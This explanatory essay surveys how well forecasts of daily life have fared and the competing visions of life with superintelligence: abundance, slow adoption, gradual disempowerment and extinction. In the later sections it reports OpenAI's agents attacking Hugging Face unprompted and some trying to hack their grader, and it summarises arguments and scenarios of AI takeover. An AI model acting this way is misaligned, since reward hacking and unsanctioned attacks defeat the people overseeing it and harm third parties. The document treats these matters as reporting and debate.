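People can also expect too much from a change in their circumstances. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at universities in the Midwest and southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, and others guessed how satisfied a student like themselves would be in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions reported the same satisfaction, but those asked to guess expected Californians to be happier, whichever region they lived in themselves.

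Much of the mistake comes from the weather, an obvious difference that comes to mind first when people compare the two regions. People who live there mostly think about exams, money, friends and what to have for dinner. Schkade and Kahneman called the error a focusing illusion. People who judge a life by one striking feature give that feature more weight than it has for the person living the life.

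A question such as "how happy would you be if nobody had to work?" can lead people to make the same mistake. They think about the missing job and overlook the family arguments, bad backs and neighbours' barking dogs that would presumably remain. Gloomy questions, such as how you would feel living among machines cleverer than you, can mislead people in the same way. Together, the two illusions can lead people to imagine that their tastes will stay the same while their happiness changes greatly.

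But California and Ohio are fairly similar places to be a student, and some changes in circumstances have lasting effects. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, return fully to their earlier level of satisfaction, even after finding work again. The focusing illusion is therefore a reason to doubt a quick answer about how a new life would feel, but it does not justify assuming that people would adapt to any change.

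### The ladder of intelligence

Urban drew intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees one step below us and machines able to climb far above. Like Vinge, he concluded that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence would do.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected this picture in 2017, arguing that intelligence consists of many abilities and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from stupid to clever. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but people are better at most other things. A calculator is better than any of us at arithmetic. Kelly therefore considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He also denied that human minds are general-purpose, and said that any mind faces trade-offs, like a Swiss Army knife that does many jobs, none of them very well.

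The argument about the ladder doesn't rule out a machine that is smarter than people. If a machine beat people on all of a hundred separate abilities, it would come out ahead however much each ability mattered, so nobody would need a single scale to call it smarter. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes something close to this. The dispute then depends on whether Kelly is right about trade-offs, because if he is, such a machine would be impossible.

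Events since 2017 count partly against Kelly. General-purpose models now both write software and prove famous theorems, and researchers report the kind of trends in AI capabilities that he then said he could find no evidence for. But GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble working out what its user wants, which shows that a model's abilities can still be very uneven.

Even if Kelly is right about trade-offs, daily life could change enormously. He observed that machines as a class can outdo any person's physical feats, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. Tractors, looms and washing machines transformed people's days even though each did only a narrow range of work. A thousand specialised AIs, each superhuman at one job, might likewise change medicine, war or the price of food. The changes would probably arrive unevenly, and there might be no single day when machines overtook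 us.

The ladder can therefore make people expect too much from a single success, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public generally judges AI by its most impressive visible output, partly because most people have little prolonged experience with it. The post offers no experimental evidence, but the reasoning is plausible.

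People also tend to imagine a superintelligence as a very clever person, such as a butler or a tyrant, and everyday talk of machines that "think" and "want" encourages this. They can then expect too little, because a superintelligence could be in a million homes at once and a person can't. They can also expect boredom, pride or resentment, which people evolved to feel and a machine might lack. Kelly suggested thinking of AI as an alien. Aircraft fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has, and he expected artificial minds to be just as unlike ours.

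### When the change alters the judge

Even a person free of all these biases would face a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul set out in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The usual advice for a hard choice is to estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for you, then multiply:

expected value = sum of (probability of an outcome × its value to you)

Paul argued that this method fails for some experiences in two ways. People who have never tasted durian, a pungent Asian fruit, cannot know what it tastes like, so they cannot say how much they would value the taste. Other experiences also change what a person cares about. In Paul's main thought experiment, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say life is wonderful and they would never go back, but they are judging as vampires. You might find their life repugnant now and love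 it afterwards, and the method does not determine which set of preferences should count.

Paul's real-life examples include having a first child. Parents often say that they could not have known what it would be like, and that it changed what mattered to them. Since people cannot base such a choice on how the new life will feel, she proposed that they ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

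The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that ordinary decision theory can handle such choices, because a person can be uncertain about their own future values just as they are about the weather. Suppose Ann values her present life at 3. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value a new life at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −5. The new life's expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is more than 3, so she should choose it. She doesn't need to know what the new life is like, only how likely she is to value it at each level. In later work, Pettigrew suggested weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves.

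His reply works best where evidence exists. A couple who want to know how they might feel about parenthood can ask thousands of parents. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence, so Ann's 60% would rest on little evidence. The choice would also not be hers alone, because a whole society would go through the change, including people who had voted against it.

Later approval would also be hard to interpret if, as Bostrom expects, a superintelligence is good at persuasion. If people in 2060 say they are content, it will matter whether they came to that view themselves or a machine talked them into it.

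### Why good futures read badly

Writers have long struggled to make a perfect world sound attractive. In his 1943 essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, George Orwell noted that preachers who terrified their congregations with detailed accounts of hell had little to say about heaven beyond words like "bliss". He thought the poor Cratchit family's Christmas dinner in *A Christmas Carol* was more convincing than any utopia, because their happiness is brief and incomplete.

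In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, gives three reasons why descriptions of utopia tend to be unappealing. A world without serious conflict sounds dull. It also sounds uniform, because a writer has room to describe only a few ways of living, and readers assume that everyone lives that way. And anything very different from the present feels alien. These are faults in the descriptions, so a future could be good even if every account of it were dreary.

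Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that a much better world ought to frighten us in some respects, just as ours would frighten a visitor from the past. Somebody from 1700 might marvel at anaesthetics but be appalled that unmarried couples live together openly, or that few people in some countries go to church. Many of us would call those changes progress, or at least harmless, but the visitor has not lived through the arguments that changed people's minds. If Yudkowsky is right, a future that pleases today's readers in every detail is probably too much like the present to be a good guess. But his argument doesn't help us tell which shocking futures are good, and somebody promoting a bad one could use it too.

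Disasters are easier to picture. A catastrophe gives a story the conflict it needs, and the writer only has to take away things readers already value, such as their children or homes, without persuading them to want anything new. Each added detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, and just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. People may therefore judge disaster more likely than they otherwise would.

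Urban argues that the familiar disasters in films can also make the dangers of AI seem unreal. He quotes the author James Barrat, who compares warnings about AI to a public health agency issuing a serious warning about vampires.

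## How well have past forecasts of daily life turned out?

People have published forecasts of ordinary life for well over a century, and many of the dates they named have passed. Reviewers of the best-known collections have usually found that between a third and a half of the predictions came true, though one found far fewer. The rate depends a good deal on which predictions reviewers collect and how strictly they judge them.

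### The year 2000, from 1900 and from 1967

In December 1900 the journalist John Elfreth Watkins published a list of predictions for the next hundred years in the Ladies' Home Journal. He said they came from leading American scientists and scholars, each speaking about their own field. He correctly expected people to send photographs over any distance by telegraph. He wrongly expected Nicaragua and then Mexico to join the United States, and 350 to 500 million people to live in "America and its possessions". The 2000 census counted 281 million in the United States.

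Some of Watkins's predictions were half right. He expected armies and scientists to use "air-ships" but thought they would never compete with ships and surface transport for passengers, as quoted in Rose (2007), *The next (last) 100 Years*. Mental Floss' *Fact Check* checked 26 of the predictions and found both remarkable hits and clear misses. Language Log's *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas* judged them more successful than most science fiction, but neither article says what share came true.

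In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

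Most of the successes were in computers and communications, where about 80% of the forecasts were right. In every other field, fewer than half were. The economist John Kay noticed the same split in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone in 1966 who projected past rates of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

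Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. The wording could mean something weaker, but they also gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, for 25 innovations they listed as "less likely", so they presumably thought each of the main 100 was likelier than that.

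### One futurist, four scores

Holden Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for getting it right. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, leaving out their stories, and sorted hundreds of predictions into correct, incorrect and ambiguous. Karnofsky concludes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the three did about as well as a thoughtful person might at anything they tried.

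The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in 2022. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing favourites, and all of them did badly. He compared them with some people he remembered as good predictors, and warned that choosing people this way could bias the result. The good predictors knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes, while the bad ones tended to apply one big idea to everything.

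| Whose forecasts | Who judged them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Eight experts, for Albright | About 45% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 47% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 44% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer, picked from memory | Luu | 50% |

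Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who scores his predictions. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time, but when Luu checked the list of predictions that one article cited in support of that figure, only 7% were right. Karnofsky describes two other projects that scored the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They found about as many true predictions as false ones for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019.

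In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then grow as they aged. Luu found that the American rate at the time was about 0.2 years per year and, if anything, slowing.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a fairer way to score forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that past ones can teach us little. Many are too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable." Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result only for someone who claimed about 50% confidence, not 90%. Above all, hardly anyone recorded what ordinary educated people expected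 at the time, so nobody can tell how difficult the predictions were, or whether a 45% hit rate is impressive because they were surprising or poor because they were obvious.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The closest precedent for a forecast of life under superintelligence is the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. Keynes asked how people would live once technology had made them rich. He predicted that within a hundred years, barring major wars and great population growth, the standard of living in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high. People would then have enough to meet their needs and work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would still want something to do.

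The income forecast needed only a modest, steady rate of growth:

growth over 100 years = (1 + yearly rate)¹⁰⁰

Keynes predicted in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With four years left, he was roughly right. Output per person, after inflation, is now about seven times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain, despite a world war and population growth.

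Keynes was wrong about the 15-hour week. Full-time workers in 1930 typically worked a little under 50 hours a week. American workers now average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week over all 52 weeks. British workers average about 29 and German workers about 26. His forecast comes closer if we count hours over a whole adult life. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from age 22 to 65 works about 79,000 hours. Spread over every week from 18 to 82, that is 24 hours a week, still well above 15. People have taken much of their extra free time as longer education and retirement, which Keynes did not foresee.

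Economists disagree about why. One explanation is that people wanted more things. If hourly pay rises sevenfold and the working week falls from 48 hours to 15, income still more than doubles. People could have made that trade, but mostly chose, or had to accept, more income instead. Many of their purchases, such as air travel and antibiotics, were unavailable or rare in 1930, so Keynes could hardly have counted them among people's needs.

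Keynes distinguished the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, which he thought could be satisfied, from the wish to be ahead of their neighbours, which he thought might have no limit. Critics reply that he underestimated how much people care about being ahead. Rank is a positional good, something people value because others lack it, so people do not gain rank when everyone's income rises together.

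A third explanation is that higher pay makes time off more expensive, since someone who earns seven times as much per hour gives up seven times as much for each hour they don't work. Keynes assumed that people would work less as they got richer, but this effect encourages them to work more. Others blame inequality, because average pay can rise much more than a typical worker's pay. Inequality can't be the full explanation, since highly paid Americans tend to work longer hours than low-paid ones. Some people also work for companionship and status.

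Americans and Germans use much the same technology, but Americans work about 450 more hours a year. Economists disagree about how much of the difference comes from taxes, union bargaining, holiday law or taste, but technology alone can't explain it. So we could correctly forecast how productive machines will become and still not know how long people will work.

### Machines and habits

Many reviewers have noticed that forecasters predict machines better than they predict what people will do with them, and Keynes's essay fits this pattern. Watkins's article has many examples. He foresaw wireless telephones that would let a husband in the middle of the Atlantic talk to his wife in Chicago, but assumed the husband would be the one travelling. He also thought that by 2000 people would regard anyone who couldn't walk ten miles at a stretch as a weakling. Asimov, writing in 1964 about 2014, correctly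 expected phones with screens for reading documents, but also expected boredom to be so widespread that psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine.

Examples like these are easy to pick, but Arb's data allow a better test. Arb marked whether each prediction was only about what a technology could do or about how it would affect the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the total gives the second:

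| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted technology better than its effects. Together they were right about half the time on technology and about a third of the time on effects. This supports the pattern, though the evidence comes from three men of similar background, and Arb's scorers may have found claims about culture harder to judge.

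Part of the gap exists because a machine changes people's habits only if it exists and people want it. Kay gives the example of automated grocery shops, which were technically possible by 1998 but which people did not want. Mack adds, in the university teaching notes *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, that different societies can use the same technology in different ways.

Forecasters can also underestimate how widely people will use a technology that already exists. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of technology, writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the success of mobile phones surprised even their promoters. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000, but there turned out to be more than 100 million.

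The physicist Gerard O'Neill, whom Luu reviewed, drew nearly the opposite lesson in 1981. He thought earlier futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. Both claims can be true, because a forecaster can expect a lot of social change and still be wrong about which kind. O'Neill responded by making bolder predictions about technology, including many colonies in space by about 2010.

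### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke described two ways predictions go wrong. A failure of nerve happens when someone has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued in the early 1900s that a practical flying machine was all but impossible, shortly before the Wright brothers flew. A failure of imagination happens when the vital fact is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what stars are made of, but within about 25 years chemists and physicists could identify elements from the light they give off.

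Failures of nerve and imagination both make people expect too little, but Clarke himself often expected too much. In 1949 he predicted robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. He had plenty of nerve and imagination, but he misjudged what governments would pay for. The two failures explain why experts wrongly call things impossible, but not why space travel stayed rare.

People forecasting superintelligence could make every one of these mistakes. A person who sees test scores double year after year and expects the doubling to stop may be showing a failure of nerve. Nobody can avoid failures of imagination about discoveries that only a smarter mind could make. Someone who assumes that households will get whatever such a mind discovers may be repeating Clarke's mistake about Mars.

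### Which predictions get counted

A hit rate depends on which predictions were collected as well as on the forecaster's skill. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) points out that people promptly forget most predictions, so the old ones we still read are a selected group. Watkins, for example, is famous partly because some of his guesses came true. Selection can also favour failures, as when an article about silly predictions leaves out the sensible ones. A list of famous futurists may favour bold people over accurate ones, since cautious forecasts rarely make anyone famous. Karnofsky's choice of three novelists largely avoids this problem, because people read them for their stories.

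Every one of these scores also leaves out what the forecasters missed. Arb divided the correct predictions by the correct and incorrect ones together, which measures how often a writer was right when they made a claim. A reader who wants to know what life will be like needs a second number, the share of important changes that the writer foresaw:

share foreseen = important changes predicted ÷ all important changes that happened

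Nobody has a complete list for the bottom of that fraction. But Watkins's article didn't predict the computer or the contraceptive pill, and he could have scored 100% without mentioning either.

Forecasters may also choose dates that suit them. In the late 1980s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect it at about the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes–Garreau law" to the claim that people predict the technology they hope for will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it.

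In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they expect to die. They compared 95 dated predictions with the years in which the predictors could expect to die and found no such pattern. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, whether they were made decades ago or recently. A date that far off is close enough to interest readers and distant enough that few will check it. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's.

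### Forecasts about AI since 2022

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems because the organisers write the questions in advance and every participant gives probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

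The forecasters also overestimated some changes. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, as many earlier studies of combining forecasts had found.

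The biggest surprise was mathematics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. The next year, the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

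The panel has since revised its views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Even so, among experts who thought AI would outperform most professionals at non-physical work this century, the median expected date was 2050.

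Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters were the most pessimistic, AI experts were less so, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things that company heads expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Todd also underestimated progress. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

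Forecasts of AI's effects have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. They were close on most test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

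Bold claims about jobs have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September only one of the five it had settled was correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The wrong ones included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five hand-picked claims aren't enough to measure anyone's accuracy, but they differ in the same way as Arb's, since the correct one was about what a machine could do and most of the wrong ones were about what would happen at work.

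Good short-term forecasters may not be better guides to the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A pessimist and an optimist about the long term could have equally good records, which makes it hard to choose between them on that basis.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. People can check the answers to these questions within months, but they would have to wait twenty years to score a forecast of family life in 2046, whether it came from a program or a person.

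## What futures have been described, and where do they part?

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark listed twelve ways the world might turn out once people know how to build superintelligence. In "enslaved god", people keep it locked up and use it to produce wealth and weapons. In "protector god", it looks after people so discreetly that many of them doubt it exists. In "zookeeper", it keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals. Three of the twelve contain no superintelligence, because a police state forbids the research, people return to a life without modern technology, or they wipe themselves out first by other means. Tegmark compared the twelve in a table by whether humans exist, are in control, and are safe and happy.

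He gave no dates or probabilities, because he wanted readers to think about which world they would choose. More recent writers have mostly described how we might reach a particular future. Some expect abundance, some expect society to absorb AI slowly, and others expect people to lose their influence gradually, or to die.

### Abundance

*Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2024), is the most detailed account of a good outcome. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works on its own for weeks and runs as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

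Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry the CRISPR system, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He concludes that a shortage of clever researchers holds such discoveries back, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because cells take days to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

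He expects most infectious diseases, cancers and mental illnesses to become curable or preventable. He is less sure about poverty, where corruption and weak governments get in the way, but he hopes for growth of perhaps 20% a year in poor countries. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. Ten years of 20% growth would raise it to about $12,400, roughly China's level when he wrote. Reaching the American level of $75,000 would take about twenty years, even if the American figure did not grow.

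Everyday life in this future looks familiar. Children think of cancer as a disease of the past, as we think of scurvy, and an AI helps each household claim every benefit it is legally entitled to. Someone whose work no longer earns money might spend the day trying to bike up a mountain faster. Amodei doubts they would mind that a machine could do better, since most people today are not the best in the world at anything. He thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships with other people.

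The essay deliberately describes a world where everything goes right. It sets aside robotics, manufacturing and energy, so readers learn little about what rent or food would cost. Amodei considers work the hardest of his subjects and admits he has few clear answers.

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is shorter and calmer. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman describes self-reinforcing loops in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres, or robots build more robots. He expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. He put an average ChatGPT question at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a hundred questions would use a little over a third of the energy needed to boil a litre of water, though long tasks use far more.

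Altman expected agents to do real mental work in 2025, systems to find new insights in 2026 and robots to do real-world tasks in 2027. This year's mathematical discoveries bear out his forecast for 2026. In the 2030s he describes, people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and the new ones might look as pointless to us as office work would to a medieval farmer.

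All this depends on developers first making AI reliably do what people want in the long run, then making it cheap and keeping it from ending up in too few hands. Altman covers these conditions quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that "the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that Altman treats AI as all upside.

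Both men now talk more about danger. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubted whether our political and social systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years.

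OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Altman's 2025 essay proposed no limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, but the company's *People must remain in control of the future* does, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

### Slow absorption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI is important, but they expect people to adopt it as they adopted earlier inventions and argue that nobody should think of it as a separate species.

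Before a new method affects daily life, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. This last step is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories, giving each machine its own motor and laying the machines out in the order of the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its invention in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can kill.

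In this future, most adults still go to work. More of their work is instructing AI systems and checking what those systems do. The local clinic and school change as staff learn to use one new product after another.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They complain that many heads of AI companies overlook these human and organisational bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed, and who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

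The complaint is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses bottlenecks at length. Both sides even use the same example, drug trials. If AI made every other step instant, the speed-up would depend only on the step that stays slow:

speed-up = total time now ÷ time that stays slow

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them in trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, the drug would arrive 1.7 times as fast. To arrive ten times as fast, it would also have to finish its trials in one year. Amodei thinks this is possible, because trials take so long mainly when a drug barely works, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. Kapoor and colleagues also want faster trials, perhaps with more testing in computer simulations, but they think this would require reforms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long trials will take.

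AI has so far had a small effect on national output and employment, which is consistent with society absorbing it slowly. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI has had great successes in mathematics, but in that field a computer can check the answer.

The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, though, because AI might help to reorganise the companies that use it, whereas motors could not redesign a factory. A new company that starts with AI agents also has no established practices to change. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about organisations, so their account is less useful for understanding home life, where people can treat a chatbot as a friend without a regulator's approval.

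### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any machine rebelling, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, companies and culture serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers would have less reason to care what people wanted.

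Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue. If most of the money came from a few AI companies instead, a president might worry more about upsetting those companies than about upsetting teachers. Something similar has happened in some countries where the government gets most of its money from oil and depends little on taxpayers. But it isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

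This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of its army may fear a faster rival. Losing control in one area also makes losing it in others more likely, since companies that need few workers can spend their profits on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues give no date, and there might never be a particular day when people lose control.

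Daily life could be pleasant for a long time. Ann might have an excellent AI doctor, watch films that AI made for her, and vote for one of two candidates who both follow their AI advisers. She would notice the change when she wanted something, such as to keep her local school open, and found nobody whose job depended on listening to her.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a much faster scenario with a worse ending, though they do not present it as inevitable. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, until they make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on the streets of big cities. People befriend them, and some places give them legal rights. In 2030 the robots take over most jobs and then outnumber human voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most of the remaining people starve,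 although nobody set out to kill them. The early steps are easy to check, since 2% would mean about 160,000 robots in a city of eight million people.

The main objection is that people would see this coming. They would still have votes at the start and would still own the companies, and they could have AI advisers that might warn them they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that seeing a problem does not solve it if everyone who acts alone falls behind. They leave open how much influence people could lose before they could no longer win it back.

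### Extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a modern AI model may end up with drives nobody intended, because engineers adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well instead of writing its goals by hand. They compare this to human evolution, which favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Their descendants went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

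Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with unintended drives would rearrange the world to suit those drives. Very few of the goals it might have would require keeping people alive, they argue, and it would need the same land, energy and materials that we do. They do not say when this will happen, and they offer their story of how it might happen only as an illustration. They are confident of the outcome in the way someone could expect Deep Blue to win a chess game without knowing its moves. They expect life to seem normal, perhaps even improved by new medicines, until everybody dies, so they describe no later life with superintelligence.

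Their colleague Aaron Scher makes the same case in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He blames "our current methods and our current understanding", so his argument doesn't rule out that someone could eventually build a safe superintelligence.

Critics dispute several of the steps. The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the comparison with evolution, because engineers can watch what a model does during training and correct it, which evolution could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power and think people can limit what even a very capable system can access. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. According to TVW, he worries more that a few companies will control AI and, through it, what everybody reads and hears.

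Much depends on whether people can learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to escape and then fail on the first one that can, and that nobody would get a second try.

Each side can cite the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents pursued an aim nobody had given them, and some tried to hack the program grading them, which supports the claim that training can produce unintended drives. But the damage was small and nobody was hurt, so the attack doesn't show that such a system would defeat humanity.

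In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risks depend on people's choices and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

AI could also help kill everyone without having goals of its own. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, rival states program their drone fleets to attack whenever an enemy crosses a line. One small violation sets off a chain of automatic responses, and the drones keep fighting as the people who launched them die.

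### The questions that divide them

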